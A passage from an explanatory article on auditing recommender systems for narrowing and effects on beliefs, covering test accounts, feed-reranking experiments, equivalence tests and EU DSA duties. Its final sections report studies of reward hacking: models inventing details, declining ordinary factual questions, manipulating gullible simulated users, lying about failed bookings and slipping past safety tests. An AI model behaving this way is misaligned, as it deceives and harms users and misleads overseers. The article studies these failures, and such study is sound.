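Asking for consent makes the sample less typical. The participants in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment used Facebook more than most users and saw more like-minded content, so the researchers had to weight the results. A company can avoid this problem by not asking, which may be acceptable when it is comparing two lists of podcasts. Not asking is much harder to defend when the company expects one of the feeds to change people's politics or make them less responsive to evidence. Participants' friends don't get to consent either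 way, and randomizing whole towns would affect many more people who never agreed to take part.

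## Comparing feeds without the platform's cooperation

Most researchers can't get a platform to keep a random group of users off its recommender. Platforms rarely agree to such experiments, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research center at New York University. Researchers can still run their own accounts, change what volunteers see in their browsers or build an imitation of the platform.

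| Design | What the researcher compares | What the difference isolates | Can it measure beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | Accounts that differ in one respect, such as what they click on | The platform's response to that difference | No |
| Paired accounts | A real person's viewing and that of an account that copied the person's history, then followed recommendations | The person's choices | No |
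| Browser extension | Volunteers with reordered feeds and volunteers with ordinary ones | The effect of the reordering on people | Yes |
| Mock platform | People who get different recommendations from the researcher | The effect of those recommendations on people | Yes |

### Scripted test accounts

A sock puppet is a test account that a program operates as if a person were using it. To audit the news app, a researcher could create 60 new accounts. Twenty would open only immigration stories, 20 would open stories on all four topics equally, and 20 would open stories at random. The random accounts provide a baseline for how much any new account's feed would narrow. If feeds narrow much faster for the immigration accounts than for the random ones, the app is responding to which stories the accounts open.

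*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* describes a larger version with 360 accounts in six political groups, from far left to far right. Every account was new, had its own phone number and was registered as belonging to a man between 30 and 40, so age and gender couldn't explain differences between the groups.

The platform also has to treat the test accounts as people. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used home internet addresses in the United States, matched each account's language and time zone to its address, and tested the setup against bot detectors. Even a convincing account may not see what most people see if it uses a different version of the platform. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) points out that earlier TikTok audits mainly used the web version.

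Some accounts don't get a personalized feed. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts to seem left-leaning or right-leaning, checked whether TikTok's recommendations matched, and excluded those that still didn't match after retraining. Excluding them makes sense for studying what TikTok does once it has learned someone's politics. But the remaining accounts can't show how often TikTok personalizes feeds, because the study removed the cases in which it didn't.

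Scripted accounts also behave too regularly. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, instead had a language model decide whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, with 14 personas based on census data and a typology of political views. Each persona had 80 accounts, and the researchers randomly changed the age, gender or location that some of them showed to X. This lets them estimate:

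effect of the profile = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here π is the persona's behavior, s₀ and s₁ are two profiles, such as ages 25 and 55, and Y is a feature of the feed, such as the share of political posts. Human volunteers of different ages also click on different things, so comparing their feeds would mix the effect of age with the effect of clicks.

X's algorithmic feed contained more political, toxic, polarizing and right-leaning content than its chronological feed. Changing the profile had almost no effect on average. Within individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as expected by chance, so perhaps half of them are false positives.

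Morosini and colleagues argue that the language model's biases cancel out between accounts with the same persona. This helps when comparing profiles, but it doesn't make the accounts behave like people. If the model likes far more posts than a person would, X may give the account a feed that no person gets.

Popularity can also explain why a feed leans one way. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* estimated the political mix that test accounts would have received if recommendations had depended only on counts such as views, likes and followers, then compared it with the mix they received.

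### Separating a person's choices from the recommendations

A test account that follows recommendations shows where they lead, but not where a person would have gone. Paired accounts provide that comparison. Two accounts watch the same videos from a real person's history, so the platform has the same information about both. One account then continues with what the person watched next, while the other follows recommendations:

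gap = score of the person's path − score of the recommended path

Suppose the score measures how far right the videos lean, with zero as the center:

| | Person's path | Recommended path | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Viewer B | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

A's own choices were further right than the recommendations, so following the recommendations would have made A's viewing more moderate. Only B would have ended up further right by following them. An auditor who only followed recommendations would get 0.08 for both viewers and might wrongly conclude that the recommender pushes both to the right.

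Hosseinmardi and colleagues used this design on YouTube in early 2023. They took 120-video histories from 125 members of a US desktop panel, chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four accounts watched the first 60 videos. One account then watched the remaining 60, while the other three each followed a different rule for choosing among recommended videos. The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories, because YouTube can recommend different videos to accounts with identical histories.

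| Rule for choosing the next video | Gap | Increase in the gap per far-right video in the first 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Top video in the sidebar | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Random video from the sidebar | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Random video from the homepage | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The standard deviation of the scores was 0.08. The gaps in the table are constants from a regression that also accounts for what people had watched before, so they aren't simple averages. The gap was about 0.02 to 0.03 larger for people who had watched ten more far-right videos. Centrist viewers' own paths differed little from the recommended paths.

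The results suggest that following recommendations blindly would have made heavy partisan viewers' consumption more moderate. They don't show what people would have watched without a recommender. The histories probably include videos people found through YouTube's recommendations, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes, so the part of the gap attributed to people's choices can include past effects of the algorithm.

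A moderate path can also be narrow. For example, sixty videos from one centrist channel would score near zero. To test for narrowing, a researcher could compare the effective number of topics on each path. If it were 5 for the next 60 videos the person chose and 3 for the 60 recommended videos, the recommendations would be narrower than the person's own choices.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube adjusted when an account switched from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. On average, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. A viewer who changed habits could therefore get different recommendations fairly quickly, but the experiment didn't measure how many viewers would want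 to change their habits.

The accounts compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers acknowledge that YouTube might respond differently at normal speed. The researchers had also recorded the viewing histories up to 15 months before the experiments began. YouTube may have changed during that time, or in the more than three years since the experiments.

If a platform changes its algorithm partway through a study, paired accounts run at the same time can still be compared because both get the new version. The result may then average the effects of two algorithms, so it helps to report the gap between the accounts by date. If a study instead follows one account before and after a change in its behavior, the effect of an algorithm change could be mistaken for the effect of that behavior.

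### Training agents on real viewing

*PersonaAct*, the study of short-video platforms mentioned earlier, tries to make test accounts more realistic by training them on recordings of real people. The researchers recorded 1,719 videos shown to two people, along with how long each person watched and whether they liked, commented or shared. A program interviewed both people about their habits and reasons, then wrote a persona for each. The researchers trained a model that can process video to copy the recorded actions, then used reinforcement learning to reward closer matches to the recorded actions and watch times.

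To check realism, they tested how well the agents predicted watch times in recordings held back from training. On a measure of proportional error that runs from 0 to 2, training reduced the error from 1.16 to 0.62 for person A and from 1.36 to 0.86 for person B. The errors in seconds are less impressive:

| Average error in watch time | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without training | 6.69 seconds | 19.09 seconds |
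| Trained agent | 5.10 seconds | 19.08 seconds |
| Always guessing the person's median | About 5 seconds | About 18 seconds |

The last row is a rough estimate based on the mean, median and shortest watch time across all of each person's recordings, and it assumes that times below the median are evenly spread. By this estimate, the agents predicted watch times in seconds no better than a program that always gives the same answer. The interviews also contributed little, since A's proportional error rose only from 0.617 to 0.633 without the persona.

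The researchers then gave the agents new accounts on Bilibili and counted the categories in each window of 50 recommended videos. After 800 interactions, the count had fallen by 20% for A's agent and 40% for B's. Accounts playing randomly chosen videos would have helped show how much of this fall came from the agents' behavior.

Each agent watched 400 videos as usual, then another 400 with its watch times reversed to test whether users could escape their bubble. In the second phase, it skipped the videos it would have watched longest and lingered on those it would have skipped. Bubble Escape Potential here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the category mixes in the two phases. Feng and colleagues use the same name for a ratio, which isn't comparable with this measure.

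| Platform | Person A's agent | Person B's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

*PersonaAct* interprets a higher score as easier escape, but two samples of 400 videos can also differ by chance. If a platform drew both samples at random from 100 equally common categories, the score would be about 0.1, close to Douyin's score for B. The phases also happened one after the other, so the score includes any change the platform made in between. A second account that kept its usual behavior throughout would show how much the feed changed without a change in behavior. Because the study has only two people, it is better as a demonstration of the method than as a ranking of the three platforms.

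### Reordering volunteers' feeds

A browser extension can change a person's feed after the platform sends it and before the person sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* later published as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

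The extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added more at random positions. Participants saw their ordinary feed for three days, then either a changed or an unchanged feed for seven days.

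| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party (0 to 100), compared with controls | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals nearly include zero, but warmth moved in the expected direction in both experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

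The design measures the effect of one change to the feed, not of X's whole algorithm. An extension can also use only posts it has collected, so Piccardi and colleagues had to take the hostile posts they added from other participants' feeds. A researcher studying narrowing could use the same method to make some volunteers' feeds more varied, but only with items the extension had already collected.

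The volunteers weren't typical users. Of the 5,626 people who began screening, 1,256 finished the study. Many dropped out because they were using a phone or an unsupported browser, and the researchers excluded about a quarter of those screened because less than 5% of their feed was political. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned that the heated election and politically dense feeds may have increased the effect. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for these volunteers but doesn't show how other people would have responded.

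### Building a mock platform

On a mock platform, the researcher controls every recommendation. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. (This team is different from the one that ran the news experiment with sliders.)

In the first three experiments, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four real YouTube videos. On slanted lists, three of the four videos took the same side as the last one watched. Balanced lists had two on each side.

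The difference in exposure was fairly small because anyone who chose the one opposing video on a slanted list would next get three videos from that side. For someone choosing at random, the chance of picking a video on the starting side is 75% at the first choice, then about 63%, 56% and 53%. The average is 62%, only 12 percentage points higher than with balanced lists.

Compared with balanced lists, slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Policy attitudes barely changed, although the experiments could reliably detect a difference of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only significant effects on attitudes were in the third experiment, where slanted lists shifted attitudes in a conservative direction by 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative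 video.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommendations become increasingly extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and the researchers found no difference in attitudes between the two groups.

These experiments are good tests of what a different mix of recommendations does in one sitting. But people watched for only 23 minutes on average, and the recommendations didn't adapt to their wider viewing history. The researchers say they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of vulnerable people. They also struggled to recruit enough participants for even one session of this length, so getting people to use a mock platform for months may be unrealistic.

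A mock platform can include a feedback loop, though. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes experiments with hundreds of people in which the rankings changed in response to participants' activity.

### Testing beliefs without the platform

Test accounts and paired accounts can measure what a platform shows, but they have no beliefs for it to change. Asking a language-model agent for its opinion would measure the model's response rather than a person's. Only designs with human participants, such as browser extensions and mock platforms, can show whether a feed affects beliefs.

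Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings toward the other party, and Liu, Hu and colleagues measured policy attitudes, trust in the media and feelings toward the parties. Neither team tested whether people became less responsive to evidence. In the fourth mock-platform experiment, almost 90% of participants said they had learned something, but this doesn't show whether they changed their beliefs by the right amount.

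A researcher could end either kind of study by showing people the auditor's prediction, or similar evidence of known strength. A mock platform makes it easier to check that the evidence is new to them, since the researcher has a complete record of what each person saw there. An extension gives people more time with a changed feed and lets them keep using the real platform.

Sample size would be a serious problem. The larger of the two extension experiments had about 360 people in each group. If half of each group got the evidence and half got a placebo, the smallest detectable difference between the groups' responses to the evidence would be about 0.42 standard deviations, by the earlier formula. If the evidence moves people with an ordinary feed by 0.5 standard deviations, the changed feed would have to remove more than four-fifths of that response for the experiment to detect it reliably.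 Asking each person about several claims and adjusting for their earlier answers would help, but detecting a one-tenth reduction in the response would probably still take thousands of volunteers.

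## Auditing a deployed system

Holdout groups and test accounts can show how much a system changes what people see, but not how much change is too much. An auditor should set that limit before collecting any data. Otherwise, if the audit finds that readers no longer see half of a topic, it's easy to argue that the loss doesn't matter.

For the news app, the plan might look like this:

1. State the harm and the baseline. The harm is a loss of variety in the topics the app shows. The baseline is a randomized holdout that gets the most popular stories.
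2. Fix the indicators and their limits. The personalized feed fails if it lowers readers' entropy-based effective number of topics by 0.3 or more relative to the holdout, or lowers c₂, their response to unwelcome evidence, by 20% or more.
3. Draw the sample. The auditor picks accounts at random, with extra accounts from small groups that might otherwise be too few to study, such as speakers of minority languages.
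4. Measure at set times. The app logs exposure every month, and researchers test responsiveness in month six. Only the month-six results count, because testing every month would raise the chance of a false alarm.
5. Report by subgroup, using a list of subgroups written in advance, and for the tenth of readers who lost the most variety.
6. Name the action for each result. If the feed stays within the limits, the auditor repeats the audit in a year. If it exceeds one, the company withdraws it from the affected readers within a month. If the result is unclear, the auditor recruits more people, and the company can't expand the feed in the meantime.

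The limit on responsiveness is loose because detecting a 10% drop would take about four times as many people as detecting a 20% drop.

The 0.3-topic limit needs a justification too. The auditor could show people pairs of feeds and find the smallest difference in variety that most of them notice. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a tutorial, covers other approaches. The auditor should also use the same baseline every year, because small losses can add up. If each audit compared the app with the previous year's version, five losses of 0.25 topics would all pass, although readers would have lost 1.25 topics in total.

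### Showing that a feed doesn't narrow exposure

Suppose a small audit finds that readers with the personalized feed lost 0.15 topics relative to the holdout, with a standard error of 0.15. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a loss of 0.4 topics, so the company can't conclude that its feed doesn't narrow what people see. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often conclude that an effect is absent just because a result isn't significant.

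To support the company's claim, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Let d be the difference between the groups, m the limit and SE the standard error. The feed passes if both of these hold:

(d + m) / SE > 1.645

(m − d) / SE > 1.645

The first condition rules out a loss of m or more, and the second rules out a gain of m or more. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. An auditor worried only about narrowing can skip the second condition. In the small audit, the first value is (−0.15 + 0.3)/0.15, or 1.0, so the feed doesn't pass.

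The table shows four possible results with a limit of 0.3 topics. The first comes from the small audit, and the other three come from a larger one with a standard error of 0.05.

| Difference in topics | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalence test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | −0.40 to 0.10 | No | Fails | Unclear |
| −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.06 | No | Passes | No narrowing large enough to matter |
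| −0.15 | −0.23 to −0.07 | Yes | Passes | Some narrowing, within the limit |
| −0.50 | −0.58 to −0.42 | Yes | Fails | Narrowing beyond the limit |

Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove harm, since the first and last rows both fail. Isager recommends three-sided testing, which checks whether an effect is significantly below, within or above the limits. This works well for an audit because auditors can assign a different action to each result.

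The choice of test also changes what a company gains from a weak audit. If "no significant difference" counts as a pass, a company that wants to pass should prefer a small, noisy study. With an equivalence test, it should prefer a large one. For two equal groups and an 80% chance of passing when the feed has no effect, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / m²

If the limit m is 0.05 standard deviations, n is about 6,800 people per group, slightly more than the 6,300 needed to detect a difference of that size. But if the feed does cause a loss of 0.025, half the limit, each group needs almost 20,000 people for the same chance of passing.

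### When the average hides the harm

A feed can pass the equivalence test and still seriously harm some readers. Suppose 5,000 readers get the personalized feed and 5,000 are in the holdout. In January, every reader's effective number of topics is 6. In June, the average is still 6 in both groups, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.03, so the feed passes easily. But 500 readers with the personalized feed have dropped from 6 topics to 3, while the other 4,500 have each gained a third of a topic.

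To find those 500, the auditor can rank readers by how much variety they lost, but some readers will show large losses by chance. If random variation in the stories typically shifts a reader's measured change by half a topic, the tenth of readers with the largest measured losses will seem to have lost about 0.9 topics even if the feed had no effect. The auditor can avoid this by using stories from odd-numbered days to rank readers and an equal number from even-numbered days to measure their losses.

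| Readers | Change on odd days, used for ranking | Change on even days |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized feed, most-affected tenth | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Personalized feed, everyone else | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Holdout, most-affected tenth | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Holdout, everyone else | +0.1 | 0.0 |

The holdout's apparent losses disappear on the even days, while the losses from the personalized feed remain. The standard deviation of the changes would have been a quicker warning sign. It is 1.1 topics with the personalized feed and 0.5 in the holdout, even though the averages are the same.

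The auditor then has to find out who the 500 are. Comparing their responsiveness to evidence with the holdout's would be misleading, because the auditor picked them for something that happened after the experiment began. The auditor should instead look for traits that the app recorded before January. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 readers had new accounts, and 400 of the 500 were among them. New readers lost 1 topic on average, more than three times the limit. The auditor can compare them with new readers in the holdout, and that comparison is randomized. If new accounts weren't on the list of subgroups written in advance, the auditor should check the finding in a new sample.

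### Reading exposure and responsiveness together

If exposure has narrowed but people respond to evidence as well as the holdout does, they can probably still learn from what the feed leaves out. Auditors can then restore the missing variety for a random half of the affected readers. If those readers open the added stories and learn things the other half don't know, the feed was leaving out useful information. If they ignore the added stories, the narrower feed may have matched their interests, although they could still be missing something important.

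When a feed is varied but people respond too little to evidence, the problem is harder to fix because adding variety may not help. The auditor should first check that the feed is varied in viewpoints as well as topics. The auditor should then give people evidence from two sources with equally good records, one often attacked in the feed and one never mentioned there. If people respond too little to the attacked source but normally to the other, they have probably learned to distrust the attacked one. If they respond too little to both, the problem is more general.

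When both variety and responsiveness to evidence fall, the auditor should check whether they fell among the same kinds of readers. If new readers lost variety while long-standing readers became less responsive, the company may have two separate problems. If the same readers show both changes, the auditor can give a random half of them a varied feed and repeat the evidence test two months later. A recovery would suggest that the narrow feed was keeping their responsiveness low. If they don't recover, the narrow feed may still be the cause, because a feed's effects can outlast it, as they did on X. Repeating the test with new users would avoid this problem.

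### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires some of this auditing from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population. According to the second annual report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from their algorithms. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, and publish their reports.

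An independent auditor must check their compliance every year. The EU's audit rules, as quoted in *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), describe an audit method as "measurements, experiments or other checks", which seems broad enough to include a holdout. If the auditor finds deficiencies, the company must correct them, document what it did and undergo another evaluation, as *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains.

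Two other duties could help people outside the company. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that services with recommender systems must offer an option without profiling, and that designated services must give vetted researchers access to data. The option without profiling gives researchers a baseline for experiments like the one by Gauthier and colleagues on X. Data access has been slower to arrive. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, complained of an "ongoing lack of access to data" in its brief *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, which covers the first round of reports.

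Companies must assess risks that include harm to media pluralism and civic discourse, and narrowing seems to fall within these. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how recommender systems can create filter bubbles. The risks companies must assess don't explicitly include reduced responsiveness to evidence, so it would probably have to count as harm to civic discourse.

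The law doesn't specify how companies should measure either effect and, as *Click, Branch, Audit* notes, leaves the choice of indicators open. The Board's report doesn't help much, because it doesn't endorse any company's measures as good practice and nothing in it is intended as guidance on compliance.

### What companies have published

The published reports describe recommender systems but give outsiders little they could use to measure narrowing. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) reviews reports released in late 2025 for Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. The two groups found no metrics for exposure diversity, no baseline figures and no comparison with what would have happened under other measures. Their review mentions no test of how users' beliefs respond to evidence. Both groups campaign for stronger democratic safeguards,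 but readers can check these findings against the public reports.

TikTok came closest to naming the problem. In a passage the Board quotes, the company lists exposure to "Concentrated Content" as a possible risk to younger users' mental well-being, because some content "may be problematic if viewed repeatedly". ISD, a research group, used test accounts during the 2025 German election to obtain TikTok's "diversification labels", which the company says it uses to categorize content and diversify the feed. TikTok could measure concentration by using those labels and a log of what each person saw to calculate an effective number of categories for every user.

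Several companies rate their risks without explaining what the ratings mean. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reports that TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without showing how it reached that rating, and that X sorts risks into three tiers without disclosing the thresholds between them. An outsider trying to check Google's ratings would face the same problem. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) says the company developed its own method without regulatory guidance. Google wrote 42 statements of possible harm, estimated the severity and probability of each, then estimated how much risk remained after its safeguards.

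Companies can choose to publish numbers that reveal little. ECNL describes how X estimated the accuracy of a label that restricts a post's reach. About 2% of the labeled posts led to appeals, and X reversed its decision in 1% of those cases, so X concluded that the label was about 99% accurate. This estimate leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. A platform could make the same error if it measured narrowing by counting complaints about repetitive feeds, since people may not notice what their feeds leave out.

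ISD found that independent auditors defined a recommender's "main parameters" differently, which made their reports hard to compare. KGI found that the first assessments and audits were vague about data, metrics and methods. Another KGI report, *Measuring Risk I*, compared Meta's and TikTok's assessments with internal documents from US lawsuits and found significant gaps between what the companies claimed publicly and how they handled the risks. An auditor should therefore ask for the raw logs as well as the company's summary.

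Regulators can act when an assessment is inadequate. The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok didn't properly assess how features such as infinite scroll and its personalized recommender could harm users' well-being, IT-Online reports. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. The case is about compulsive use, but the Commission could presumably question an assessment of narrowing on similar grounds.

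### AI assistants under the same rules

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with these duties. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* says the Commission considers ChatGPT a hybrid service because it answers prompts and can search the web. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

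It is unclear how the duties will apply to answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web, which could be just as one-sided. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions the designation raises to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service. Other assistants with web search could come under the same rules if they have enough EU users, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* advises such services to start assessing their risks now.

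OpenAI could include the tests described earlier for one-sided answers and responsiveness to evidence in its first assessment. The DSA doesn't specify indicators, so OpenAI could also leave these tests out unless the Commission or an auditor asks for them.

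## Which indicators can be trained on and which should be kept for audits

A training penalty can prevent narrowing before anyone uses a system, whereas an audit finds it only after the system has affected some people. But a system trained on an indicator may learn to improve the number without producing the intended benefit, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Developers therefore have to decide which indicators to train on and which to keep for checking whether the training worked.

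*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of how a good measure can fail. A system can produce three outputs, and its reward gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to a misleading score.

| Output | Frequency before training | True quality | Misleading score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
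| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88, so a developer who checked the reward would probably trust it. But C has the highest reward and the lowest quality. If training maximizes the reward, the system will always produce C, and average quality will fall from 0.74 to 0.40.

### How a system could game each indicator

Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so a system can game an indicator without intending to cheat. If lower positions count for less, the news app gains less from using token stories at the bottom of the feed to avoid a diversity penalty, but it can still exploit mistakes in the topic labels. Suppose the labeling software marks an immigration story as sport because it mentions a footballer. The story gets the clicks of an immigration story and avoids the penalty, so training will favor stories like it.

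Stories can be correctly labelled by topic and still lack a variety of viewpoints. The rail sceptic's stories covered four topics, but all came from writers who think the government wastes money. If the developer adds a penalty for one-sidedness, an assistant could avoid it by presenting only the weakest arguments for the other side.

Serendipity is easy to game when clicks stand in for value, because the app can insert random stories with shocking headlines.

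A system could also make people seem responsive to evidence by making them credulous. If the test always used evidence as strong as the auditor's prediction about the rail line, an assistant could get a perfect score by teaching users to change their beliefs by the same large amount whenever anyone cites an expert. Also testing people with weak evidence and placebos would reveal this.

If simulated users provide the training signal, the system may learn behavior that works only on them. For example, it might end every conversation by telling the user to stay open-minded, which might make a simulated user accept the auditor's prediction immediately, while real people ignore the advice. Researchers are already building simulators for training. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes one that was built with 435,000 samples from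 the records of 2.5 million users and predicts users' reactions to items.

These are arguments about what could happen. The experiments below show similar gaming of other measures, but none of them trained systems on diversity or responsiveness to evidence.

### Evidence from reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when this training goes too far. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the reward model's score kept rising while performance on a "gold" standard peaked and then fell. The gold standard was another reward model, kept fixed and used in place of human judgments, so the experiment didn't directly measure what people thought of the answers.

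Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the improvement was real. They trained small language models against one reward model and scored the results with two larger ones that served as the gold standard. They then calculated:

capture index = 1 − (rise in gold score) / (rise in trained score)

An index of 0 means all the improvement was real, 1 means none of it was, and anything above 1 means quality fell. After 600 training steps, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66 for all four combinations of language model and reward model. The gold score mostly leveled off instead of collapsing. The researchers attribute this to a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

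The models learned different behavior depending on the reward model. Neither reward model could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained against it invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about things that don't exist, such as made-up studies, laws and companies. The other gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and models trained against it left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

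A developer could look for such quirks before training on a diversity measure. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of answers that had nearly the same gold score but very different scores from the trained reward model. The developer could similarly find pairs of feeds that people consider equally varied but that get very different scores on the indicator, then check what causes the difference.

Training on an indicator sometimes raises its score with hardly any real improvement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward based on surface features of its answers. That reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

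### Models that exploit some of their users

The measures in those experiments came from software. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead repeatedly trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and gullible users gave positive ratings when it encouraged harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in conversations with them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

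In another setting, a model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model trained on the filtered data stopped lying but began talking people out of making the booking, which would be harder to detect. Filtering was still useful in other settings, where it often reduced harmful behavior.

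The results also suggest that audits can miss manipulation. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. When only 2% of users were gullible, the scores before and after training did not differ. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

Averaging responsiveness across users could hide an equally targeted effect. Suppose c₂, the measure of response to unwelcome evidence, is normally 0.5, and an assistant reduces it to zero for 2% of users. The average falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, a 2% drop, which is far below the 20% limit in the news app's audit plan. An audit should therefore include extra people from groups that might be easy to influence.

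*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives more evidence that training on simulated people can have harmful side effects. El and Zou trained two open language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where the proportion containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but the other model's posts contained disinformation less often after training.

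The simulated audience was realistic enough for some of the gains to carry over to people. Human participants preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. Williams and colleagues didn't test their models on real users, and they chose settings where they expected harmful behavior to earn good ratings. Their experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how common it is in deployed assistants.

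### The case for training on indicators anyway

Leaving an indicator out of training doesn't protect what it measures. If narrow feeds get more clicks, a system trained only on clicks will narrow them. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when their reward model gave higher scores to invented details, which then increased. Agreement with users' wrong answers, which their reward models neither penalized nor favored, didn't increase. Adding a penalty for low diversity can at least offset some of the reward for narrowing that comes from training on engagement.

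A partly gamed penalty may also be better than none. In the same experiments, 34% to 59% of the improvement was real. If a penalty raises a feed's measured variety by one effective topic and half of that gain comes from mislabeled stories, readers still gain half a topic. And if an audit takes six months, a problem could affect readers for that long before the audit finds it.

This argument is strongest for diversity measures, because their worst failures mostly waste effort. It is weaker for measures of belief, because a system could game them by changing how people reason.

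He et al. suggest using the Martingale Score, which tests whether current beliefs predict how those beliefs later change, as a training objective for language models' own reasoning. They propose checking whether the Brier score, which measures forecasting errors, falls along with it. They haven't tried this yet, but success would be evidence that the Martingale Score is useful beyond forecasting.

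The Brier check is essential because a model could improve its Martingale Score without making more accurate forecasts. It could get a perfect score by never changing its first answer, or hide its entrenchment by stating its beliefs erratically.

When the correct answers are available, it's probably better to train on the Brier score and keep the Martingale Score for auditing the result. A model can't improve its expected Brier score by reporting a probability other than its actual estimate. The Martingale Score is more useful for questions with no known answer, such as those from r/ChangeMyView. But on those questions, nobody could tell whether training on the score had improved the model's reasoning or just stopped its stated beliefs from changing.

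### Removing the incentive to influence users

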